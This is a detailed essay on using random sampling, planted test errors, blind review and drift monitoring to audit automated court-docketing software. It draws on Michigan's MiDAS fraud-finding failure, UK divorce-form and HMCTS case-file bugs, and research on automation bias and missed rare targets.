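Small samples work well for finding errors when software fails badly. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accuse people of benefit fraud without a person checking each finding. Grant Bauserman was one of the people who later sued over it. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910 and took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, the agency declared its findings against him "null and void".

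Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state later reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged as fraud. It found that 20,965 of those reviewed weren't fraud, an error rate of 93%.

That figure is correct for those cases, but the full review produced a lower one. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The agency doesn't explain the drop from 93% to 85%. Even a batch of 22,427 cases can differ from the rest if it wasn't drawn at random. The rates also depend on what the agency counted as wrong. It says that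 in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended any fraud.

With either error rate, a handful of checks would have been enough to raise the alarm. At 85%, one randomly chosen finding had an 85% chance of being wrong, and two had a 98% chance of including at least one that was wrong. A single mistake doesn't prove that a system is hopeless, so suppose an official had pulled 20 findings at random. If at least 15 of the 20 are wrong, the official can be 95% confident that more than half of all the findings are wrong. At an error rate of 85%, a sample of 20 meets that test about 93% of the time, and at 93% it almost always does. (These are calculations from the later reviews.)

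By the same reasoning, if the auditors chose San Diego's ten mental health files at random, finding six faulty ones implies with 95% confidence that the error rate there is above 30%.

The Michigan sample would have had to come from the fraud findings, because twenty cases drawn from all unemployment claims might not have included a single fraud finding. Similarly, 76 random filings handled by the Tarrant robots would include only about one that the software had returned to the filer. Even if every such return were wrong, the office could easily miss the problem.

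It is harder to know whether a reviewer at the time would have recognised the errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had played some part. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a quarter, which could make people seem to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor disallowed this practice only later. A reviewer who followed the agency's method would have approved those findings, so a bigger sample wouldn't have helped. About 4,950 of the errors came from this one rule, so they weren't independent. Once the agency knew the rule was wrong, it could look for the same mistake in every other file.

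Other faults were easier to see. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted by Government Technology, describes a landscaping worker whom MiDAS accused of fraud although he had correctly reported quitting his job. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency kept issuing unchecked findings for more than 15 months afterward.

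According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges upheld the agency on appeal in only 8% of the fraud cases that the state auditor examined. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this figure didn't measure the system's overall error rate, but it was another warning sign and a good reason to read 20 files chosen at random.

The agency eventually refunded more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

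### Errors too rare for a sample to rule out

Exposed Social Security numbers present the opposite problem, because they may be very rare, but a single one can do serious harm. Suppose the software exposes a number in one of every 10,000 filings, which at Tarrant's volume is about two a year. A monthly sample of 76 has less than a 1% chance of including one of these filings, and a full year of sampling has about a 9% chance. The office would have to keep sampling for about seven and a half years to have an even chance of finding one.

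Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean filings. The example office would need more than a year and a half to check that many if it reviewed every filing, or almost 33 years if it reviewed 76 a month. At 2.15 minutes each, the checks would take over 1,070 hours. Even then, there could still be nearly two exposures a year.

A smaller sample provides much weaker evidence. If reviewers find no exposures in 299 filings, the error rate could still be 1%, or about 180 exposed filings a year.

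A large office can reach 29,956 filings much sooner, since that is only about 3% of Dallas County's yearly filings. But at that volume, one exposure in 10,000 filings means 98 a year. IPPC describes the same problem with shipments, where a 1% infestation means 10 infested units in a shipment of 1,000 and 100 in a shipment of 10,000. It therefore lets inspectors set the limit as a number of infested units per shipment. A court could likewise set a limit on exposures per year. If the limit is zero, though, sampling saves almost no review, because the office has to check 95% of its filings to have a 95% chance of finding a single faulty one.

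## Whether reviewers still catch errors when errors are rare

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that reviewers notice every error in the filings they check. If a clerk notices only 70% of errors, 299 filings in which the clerk found none no longer show that the error rate is below 1%, because some may contain errors the clerk missed. An office can't tell from ordinary review how often this happens, because it has a record only of the errors its reviewers caught.

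### Two ways to miss an error

Suppose the software labels a motion as a notice. One clerk, who has seen the software get everything right all week, approves the entry without opening the document. This is complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. Another clerk opens the document, reads "Motion to Compel" at the top, and still approves "notice" because that was the software's label. This clerk shows automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output over other available evidence.

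*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* says researchers generally speak of complacency when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and therefore misses a failure. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the usual definition of automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a clerk overlooks an unflagged Social Security number. In an error of commission, they follow the machine's wrong answer, as the clerk who approved "notice" did.

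Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that the two problems overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. A clerk's office can still separate them roughly if its review screen records which documents each clerk opened. Errors in unopened documents call for changes to workload or supervision. If clerks opened the documents and still approved the errors, hiding the software's answer until they have formed their own would probably help more.

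### Experiments on monitoring reliable machines

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the alternating one.

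When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. A clerk who approves filings between phone calls and visitors at the counter is more like the participants who also had to fly the plane. An office could therefore give reviewers a period with no other duties, which would take little staff time if they check only a sample.

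Higher reliability made monitoring worse in two later studies. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures, including a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants trusted the system more as its reliability rose, and they monitored it less well as they gained experience with it. Monitoring was poorest on the more demanding displays. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiments, adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation were worse monitors overall.

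In a 1999 study of errors of omission and commission, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that volunteers with the aid had far lower response rates than those with only the flight instruments. If clerks behave similarly, those who see the software's flags could miss problems they would find by reading the filing unaided.

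Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A memo telling clerks to be careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Misses when the target is rare

Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare, even if no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered images for a target, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on the same problem.

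One explanation for missing rare targets is that people who seldom find anything give up sooner on each image. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. In their experiment, 60 people looked for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches.

People's chance of finding a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are in general. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely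 to Be Missed*.

A clerk who finds wrong document types every day may still be poor at finding exposed Social Security numbers, which at one exposure in 10,000 filings would be far rarer than the game's rarest class of items. If clerks also caught 27% of them, an office would need about 111,000 clean filings, instead of 29,956, to show that the exposure rate was below one in 10,000. The 27% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the figure for clerks.

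Some evidence suggests that rarity has a different effect when people never learn whether their answers were right. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, 106 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with feedback after every search. They missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on their misses, but they reported more targets that weren't there when targets were rare.

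Clerks rarely hear about the errors they miss, so they may be more like Cox's second group and "correct" filings that were already right. But Cox's rare targets were far more common than errors in a good filing system, so it's unclear how clerks would behave at error rates of 1% or below.

### People checking AI output

Most recent experiments on people checking AI output involve tasks that differ from a clerk's work. The closest is a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer. Review screens often make correcting an entry harder than approving it. If approval takes one click but a change means opening a menu,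 retyping a field and giving a reason, a tired clerk has an incentive to approve.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that training can help somewhat. In its experiment, participants made their own identification before seeing advice from an AI system. Switching to a wrong answer counted as automation bias, and the rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among West Point cadets. This doesn't contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, since the cadets still showed some bias. The cadets were also no better at accepting correct advice, which they still resisted. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how well either group would notice something the AI had left out.

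People's own accounts of their checking are more reassuring, but they are weak evidence. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many reported checking AI output, for instance by comparing it with other online sources, but their answers don't show how many mistakes they caught.

None of these experiments used court clerks, and there are reasons to expect clerks to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field. When experts did show bias on familiar tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the other studies used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer.

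A filing also stays on screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the same is true of screening images, whereas people in older vigilance experiments watched for signals that appeared briefly and vanished. Checking a document type is more like comparing two labels than searching a cluttered picture, so the experiments on rare targets may overstate how often clerks miss a wrong document type. Those experiments seem more relevant to finding a bank account number on page 31 of an exhibit.

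Researchers have found that even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Laboratory sessions are short, while a clerk may use the same software for years, and in Bailey and Scerbo's studies monitoring got worse with experience. Complacency and rare-target misses probably do affect clerks, but the experiments can't supply a detection rate for a particular office, so each office has to measure its own.

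### Better software and smaller samples

When an office improves its software, errors become rarer among the filings a clerk sees. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the clerk goes from one faulty filing in 20 to one in 200, and the rare-target effect should get stronger. Switching to random sampling afterward doesn't make errors any rarer among the filings reviewed. If 1% of all filings are faulty, then on average 1% of a random sample is faulty too, whether the office checks 1,530 filings or 76.

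Sampling reduces the workload. In the example office from the previous section, checking 76 filings takes less than three hours a month, so reviewers could spend twice as long on each one and still finish in under six hours. They could also work in short sessions, which should help if they miss most errors because their attention wanders.

The drawback is that reviewers get less practice. Under full review, they handle about 15 faulty filings a month. A monthly sample of 76 contains less than one on average, so if four clerks share the work, each will see a faulty filing about once every five months. A clerk could easily forget what the less common errors look like. The laboratory studies vary how often targets appear within a session, so they provide little evidence about gaps of several months.

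A falling number of corrections is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the software gets 2% of filings wrong and reviewers notice 80% of the errors, so they correct 16 filings in every 1,000. If the reviewers become complacent and notice only 40%, corrections drop to 8 in 1,000. The error rate seems to have halved, although the software hasn't changed. A manager might take this as a reason to cut review further. (These figures are illustrations.)

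### How missed errors change the sample size

If the software's error rate is p and reviewers detect a fraction d of errors, a reviewer finds an error in a randomly chosen filing with probability d × p. The chance that n filings all look clean is therefore (1 − d × p)^n. With a detection rate of 70% and an error rate of 1%, reviewers find errors in only 0.7% of filings on average, so ruling out a 1% error rate at 95% confidence takes 427 filings in which reviewers find no errors.

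| Detection rate | Clean filings needed to show an error rate below 1% | Upper bound after 299 clean filings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 332 | 1.1% |
| 70% | 427 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 998 | 3.3% |

The adjustment is modest as long as reviewers catch most errors. A sound conclusion requires reading only 128 more filings, which an office that still checks everything will do within days. Finding out which row of the table applies is harder. The calculation also assumes that every error is equally easy to notice. If reviewers catch nearly all wrong case numbers but almost no exposed data, the office needs a separate detection rate for each.

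Full review also achieves less when reviewers miss errors. Of the roughly 15 errors a month in the example office, reviewers with a 70% detection rate correct about 11 and leave four or five on the docket. Giving up full review would lose the office about 11 corrections a month, since the other errors get through anyway.

### Coding the filing before seeing the machine's answer

In a blind review, the clerk reads the filing and enters the case number, document type and other fields without seeing the software's entries. The system then compares the two sets, and a second clerk settles any differences. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on people using AI advice, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

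Blind review also changes the clerk's task. A clerk who checks the software's entries is looking for a rare mistake and will usually be right to click "approve". In blind review, the clerk codes every filing from scratch, so agreeing with the software takes no less effort than disagreeing. That should weaken the rare-target effect for document types and case numbers. It probably won't help much with exposed data, because the clerk still has to search for something that is rarely there.

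The office should save the clerk's first answer before showing the software's. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered on their own first, and some still switched to the machine's wrong answer. If the system records only the final entry, a clerk who switches will appear to have agreed with the software from the start.

Blind review takes about as long as processing the filing by hand. Doing it for all 1,530 filings would eliminate the savings from automation, but a sample of 76 takes less than three hours a month, so blind review is best suited to sampling. It doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a clerk and the software can misread a blurred case number in the same way.

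### Second reviewers and rotation

If two reviewers each notice 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they notice 91%, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work by Wolfe and others in which the second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, so a pair found no more than the better searcher did alone. Later studies disagree about whether a second reader helps with rare targets.

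A second reviewer is still useful for estimating the detection rate. Suppose two clerks check the same filings separately and each finds 20 errors, with 14 errors found by both. The first clerk found 14 of the second clerk's 20 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 70%. Dividing 20 × 20 by 14 gives an estimated total of about 29 errors. The clerks found 26 between them, so about three are still undiscovered.

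This estimate will be too optimistic if both clerks miss the same kinds of errors, for example because neither opens the attachments. The method also needs many errors. At an error rate of 1%, each clerk would have to check nearly 2,900 filings, so an office should do this while full review is still in place.

Rotation has less direct support. In the 1993 experiment, monitoring of constant automation got worse after about 20 minutes, which supports short sessions. Moving clerks to other work for months might undo some of the decline that Bailey and Scerbo saw with experience, but clerks would also lose familiarity with the local codes. Rotating reviewers within a day seems sensible and costs almost nothing. An office would have to test whether longer rotations improved its detection rate.

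### Planted errors and what they do to reviewers

An office can also put known errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using a system called Threat Image Projection that many countries require. Software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

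Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research showing that detection improved at airports with the system compared with airports without it. Screeners also said the system made their job more engaging. These results are encouraging, but the performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't say much about which settings work best.

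Becker and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a known target, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the real targets. It worked about equally well whether the researchers scattered the extra displays through the session or grouped them in the middle. In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, planting targets raised the average detection rate from 68.7% to 74.4%.

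The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. When students searched for both a T and an O but only one was ever planted, their detection of the other didn't improve. Eye tracking in the third experiment may explain this, since students looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted target and didn't inspect more shapes overall. By the same logic, a court that plants only wrong document types may train its clerks to look at document types without improving their search for exposed bank details.

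Feedback improved accuracy overall, but most of the benefit of planting targets seemed to come from making them feel more common. Feedback may have mattered more for the rarely planted target, since accuracy on it improved only in the group that received feedback. A clerk's office should therefore tell reviewers promptly when they miss a planted error, especially one of an uncommon kind.

Planting errors for reviewers to find can make them too quick to flag problems. Chen and Howe compared two ways to screen simulated mammograms with about the same workload. In one, two people viewed each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images with planted targets, which raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people in the second arrangement found more real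 targets but also raised more false alarms. They were about as good as the first group at telling images with targets from those without, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

The students in Becker's experiments raised hardly any false alarms, perhaps because a T is unmistakable once seen. A wrong case number is similarly clear-cut, but the correct label for a document headed "Notice and Motion" is debatable, and a clerk who expects to find errors may change a label that was right.

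Under full review, small changes in the false alarm rate have a large effect. The example office has about 1,515 correct filings a month and 15 faulty ones. As an illustration, if planting raised the detection rate by ten percentage points, reviewers would correct one or two more errors a month. If it also raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point, they would wrongly change about 15 more correct filings. A second clerk should therefore confirm each correction before it takes effect, which would take little work because corrections are few.

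### Estimating the detection rate

Suppose an office plants 50 errors over a year and reviewers catch 35. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If the office planted 200 errors and reviewers caught 140, the estimate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

A cautious office could use the lower end of the interval to calculate sample sizes. At a detection rate of 55%, it would need 544 filings with no errors found to show that the error rate is below 1%. Combining two cautious limits makes the result stricter than the nominal 95%, but reviewing the extra 117 filings may take less work than planting another 150 errors.

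A single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. The 35 catches might consist of all 20 planted case-number errors, 15 of 20 wrong document types, and none of 10 exposed Social Security numbers. The overall rate would be 70%, but because reviewers missed all ten exposed numbers, the 95% upper confidence bound on their detection rate for that error is only about 26%. An office worried about one kind of error has to plant enough errors of that kind to measure how often reviewers catch it.

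The planted errors must also be about as hard to notice as real ones. A set drawn from past corrections will lean toward easy cases, because reviewers noticed every error in it. Adding errors found through blind review or complaints from filers would make the set more realistic.

The number of errors planted each month also affects how clerks review. In an office that samples 76 filings a month, planting all 50 in one month would make them 40% of the review queue, and the clerks would soon review as if they expected errors. Planting four or five a month would reach 50 in about a year and disturb the work much less. Any benefit to the clerks' attention would probably be smaller too, since Becker and colleagues planted more often, adding one extra display for every five real ones in their first experiment and one for every three in the others. If planting does make reviewers more attentive,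 the measured detection rate applies only while planting continues.

### Keeping planted errors off the docket

A planted filing error should exist only on the reviewer's screen, just as the gun that airport software adds to an X-ray exists only in the image. This is easiest when the office samples filings after the filing software has docketed them, because the real entry is already in place.

1. Someone outside the review team copies a completed filing and changes one item in the copy of the software's output, such as the document type. For a test of confidential data, they use an invented number.
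2. They record the copy's identifier, the change and the correct answer in a register that reviewers can't see.
3. The copy enters the review queue alongside the real filings. Reviewers work from saved copies of both, because a look at the live docket would give the planted error away.
4. The review screen can't write to the docket or send notices to filers. It passes proposed corrections to a separate release step, which accepts only identifiers on the list of genuine filings.
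5. The system tells the reviewer straight away whether they caught the error. At the end of the day, a supervisor confirms that every planted copy has left the queue.

The release step should check each filing against the list of genuine filings, not the list of planted ones, so that the system still blocks a planted copy that someone forgot to register.

Planting errors is riskier when people check filings before docketing, because any planted error they miss would normally go straight onto the record. An office that can't put a dependable release step between the reviewer and the docket should run its tests in a training copy of the system. Clerks will know they are being tested there, so they will probably perform at their best. The extra vigilance won't last long. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of common targets fades over a few dozen searches.

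The office should tell staff that it plants errors, but not which filings contain them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. A clerk's office also depends on its reviewers' goodwill.

The office must also leave planted errors out of the software's accuracy figure. If reviewers checked 76 real filings and four planted ones, and found errors only in three of the planted ones, counting all 80 together would give an error rate of 3.75% instead of zero.

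## When past accuracy stops predicting new errors

The calculations so far assume a fixed error rate that an office can estimate by checking enough filings. But both the filings and the software change. A change in either that makes earlier accuracy figures unreliable is called drift. The fourth premise of the argument for checking less was that new filings resemble those already checked. Drift makes that premise false, often without anyone noticing.

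### What changes in a clerk's office

Many of the changes that can make past accuracy a poor predictor of new errors happen on a known date. A court redesigns a form and moves the case number to a box halfway down the page, where the software doesn't search. A new statute makes a type of record confidential, so handling it as before becomes an error. The court adds a filing code, and the software keeps choosing the nearest old one. The vendor installs an update, or the office extends the software to another case type, as Dallas County did.

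Someone at the court usually knows about these changes beforehand, so the office can check every affected filing for a while instead of waiting for a sample to reveal a problem. If a new code applies to five filings a month, checking them all takes a few minutes.

Changes in who files, and how, are harder to handle because they have no start date and nobody announces them.

### Filings by people without lawyers

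The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers has risen since chatbots became widely available. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that the share was 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterward. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 it was 22.3%. The share rose substantially in civil rights cases, barely rose in intellectual property cases, and fell in immigration and Social Security cases. How much this change affects an office therefore depends on which case types it automates.

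Each case also produces more paperwork. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted the docket entries courts made in the first 180 days of these cases. By mid-2025, the total per court was 158% above its pre-AI average. A Washington state judge told Law360 that people who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes.

It's less clear how much of this AI wrote. Shah and Levy's detector found AI-generated text in 18% of the complaints they sampled from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* gives the county estimates as 72% for people without lawyers and 34% for lawyers. The county figures exclude debt-collection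 cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, so they don't cover everything a clerk receives.

Detectors are also unreliable on legal text. One flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their estimates against filings with invented citations, which almost certainly came from AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy's reliance on a detector and cites a test in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%.

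None of this research measured whether software dockets these filings less accurately, and no other study appears to have done so. Accuracy could rise or fall. A law professor told Law360 that AI can produce pleadings more legible than handwritten court forms, which should make them easier for software to read. But Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged as AI-written contain more citations and come more often from first-time filers. Software might mistake a cited case's number for the filing's own, and first-time filers may be more likely to choose the wrong filing type.

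A change in the mix of filings can raise the software's overall error rate even if it handles each kind of filing as well as before. Suppose it gets 0.5% of lawyers' filings wrong and 3% of filings from people without lawyers. If people without lawyers submit 11% of filings, the overall error rate is about 0.8%. If their share rises to 22%, the overall rate is just over 1%, and an office with a 1% limit would exceed it. An office can watch for this by recording whether each filer had a lawyer and calculating a separate error rate for each group.

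### One wrong rule, many wrong filings

Software repeats a wrong rule in every matching filing, so a single mistake can affect many people, as a recent British tax error shows. IBTimes UK's *1.7 Million State Pensioners Affected By HMRC Error* reports that the tax authority's software calculated a year's state pension as 52 weeks at the new rate, although official guidance called for one week at the old rate and 51 at the new. The pensions department had supplied its data on the 52-week basis. About 1.7 million people saw the wrong figure, which typically cost them around £5 each. An accountancy firm spotted the mistake.

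Small clusters are the harder ones to find. Return to the example office, whose software handles 1,530 filings a month and whose staff check 5% of them at random. Suppose one filing type comes in five times a month and the software gets it wrong every time. Each of the five has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that at least one is in it is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

The chance of sampling at least one of these filings takes three months to pass one half and a year to reach 95%. The five filings add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the office could truthfully report an error rate below 1% while getting one kind of filing wrong every time. A random sample of the whole docket measures average accuracy and can't establish that every rare filing type is handled accurately.

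### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the error rate rises across all filings. The example office checks 76 filings a month and returns to full review if it finds three errors in one month.

If the error rate stays at 1%, chance alone produces three or more errors in about 4% of months, or roughly one false alarm every two years. If the rate jumps to 5%, the alarm goes off in the first month about 74% of the time, and by the end of the second month about 93% of the time. The office can act as soon as a reviewer finds the third error, without waiting for the month to end.

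Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the chance of an alarm in any month is 19%, and the average wait for one is about five months. In that time, the software would put around 150 faulty filings on the docket, about twice as many as at the old error rate.

Setting the alarm at two errors would catch the doubling sooner, but would cause false alarms in 18% of months, or about twice a year. Staff who have gone back to full review several times for nothing will probably start to ignore the alarm. Using a separate alarm for each case type adds more false alarms. With ten case types, 76 checks of each, and an alarm at three errors, at least one false alarm would occur in about a third of months.

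These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, a jump in the error rate to 5% looks like 3.5%, and the chance of catching it in the first month drops from 74% to about 50%. If reviewers become complacent, the office will also be slower to notice drift.

### Adding up the months

A monthly alarm counts only the current month's errors. Two errors each in January, February and March would not trigger an alarm set at three errors a month, although six errors in 228 filings is well above 1%. A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, keeps a running total so that several slightly bad months can together trigger an alarm.

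The office keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each month it adds the number of errors found and subtracts a fixed allowance, here one, but never lets the total fall below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit, here five.

The allowance of one error a month lies between the 0.76 expected at a 1% error rate and the 1.52 expected at 2%. While the software performs as before, the total keeps drifting back to zero. If the error rate doubles, the total tends to climb by about half an error a month. Five months with two errors each would raise it from zero to 5. The total is not allowed to fall below zero because a good year would then leave it negative, and a later deterioration would take longer to detect.

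The table compares this chart with two monthly alarms.

| Error rate | Three errors in one month | Four errors in one month | Running total of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | 24 months | 138 months | 140 months |
| 2% | 5.1 months | 15 months | 9.4 months |
| 3% | 2.5 months | 5.1 months | 4.4 months |
| 5% | 1.4 months | 1.9 months | 2.3 months |

(These are calculated average waits for an alarm, with 76 checks a month, a perfect reviewer and a chart that starts at zero.)

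The last two columns are the fairest to compare, because both rules give a false alarm about once in 12 years. The running total catches a doubling of the error rate more than five months sooner, but catches a jump to 5% slightly later. An office could use a monthly alarm for sudden failures and the running total for gradual ones, but the two together will give more false alarms than either alone.

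Neither rule makes up for a small sample. With 76 checks a month, an office that wants few false alarms will need most of a year to notice that its error rate has doubled. Checking more filings would shorten the wait.

### The divorce form that added up wrongly

In England and Wales, people going through a divorce disclose their finances on Form E. The online version calculated net assets, but a faulty formula failed to deduct certain debts. *Family Justice* (Vara, 2016), a minister's statement to Parliament, says the formula was online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015. Nobody in charge noticed until a family law specialist spotted the error in December 2015, according to Engadget's *Software error overinflates thousands of UK divorce settlements* (2015).

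HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) then reviewed all 36,527 cases with a Form E from those periods. In 3,638 of them, or 10%, the summary table showed the wrong net assets. The courts had already closed 2,235 of these cases. The wrong figure won't have changed the outcome of every closed case, since Form E is only part of the evidence and the parties often dispute or update its numbers.

Routine sampling could have caught this quickly. If someone had picked 29 of the forms at random and redone the sums by hand, there was a 95% chance that at least one total would be wrong. The two periods come to about 30 months, so courts across the country received roughly 1,200 forms a month. A national 5% sample would have been about 60 forms, with six wrong totals on average. (This assumes that the errors were spread evenly.)

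A single court would have struggled to detect the fault alone. If it received ten forms a month and checked one in 20, it would have checked one form every two months and taken 20 months on average to find its first wrong total, about as long as the fault lasted the second time. Courts that use the same software should therefore pool their samples.

The reviewer would also have had to redo the arithmetic, because checking only that the form was complete and in the right case would not have revealed the fault. The easiest safeguard was probably to test the form before publication, using an invented couple with known debts. The dates suggest that the fault disappeared in 2012 and came back with a later version, and the same test would have caught it both times. According to the Ministry of Justice's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, officials later found the same kind of fault in an old version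 of a related form, E1.

### Documents missing from case files

The second English fault involved case-management software that HMCTS introduced in 2018. The BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* (2025) drew on a leaked internal report and other documents showing that medical records, contact details and other evidence were sometimes not visible in the case files used in court. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals seems to have had the most trouble. HMCTS told the Law Gazette that only a "small number" of documents were inaccessible and that people could have found them elsewhere, such as in the parties' own bundles.

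HMCTS first looked at some of the tribunal's cases from the most recent three months, although the fault had probably existed for years. It identified 609 cases with possible problems and chose 109 (about 18%) for further investigation. One had a "potentially significant impact". HMCTS decided the risk was low and it needed no further checks.

That evidence was too weak to support such a broad conclusion. Even if HMCTS chose the 109 at random, finding one serious case among them is compatible with as many as 24 among the 609. Results from three recent months also can't show what happened in earlier years, when the software and the cases may have been different. Using new results to judge old ones reverses the mistake in the fourth premise.

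In September 2025, the minister, Sackman (2025), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, told Parliament that there was no evidence "to date" of any impact on case outcomes. A month later, Sackman (2025), in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal*, reported that HMCTS was using new digital tools to analyse the whole affected period, around 700,000 cases. In a first sample of 455 potentially affected cases, HMCTS had found one with a missing document that the judge confirmed could have changed the outcome, and it offered the parties a chance to ask for a new hearing. These results were interim. The HMCTS chief executive wrote to Parliament's Justice Committee about the work in *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin* (2026).

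The Independent considered the possibility that the 700,000 cases had the same ratio as the sample, one in 455, which would come to about 1,540 cases. But HMCTS had already picked out the 455 as potentially affected, so their rate is probably much higher than the rate among all cases.

Routine sampling would have found the missing documents only if reviewers had compared each case file with a separate record of what the parties had sent in. A reviewer who checks only the documents in the file cannot tell that a medical report is missing. An HMCTS briefing suggested that staff would spot anomalies and correct them by hand, which was optimistic for the same reason.

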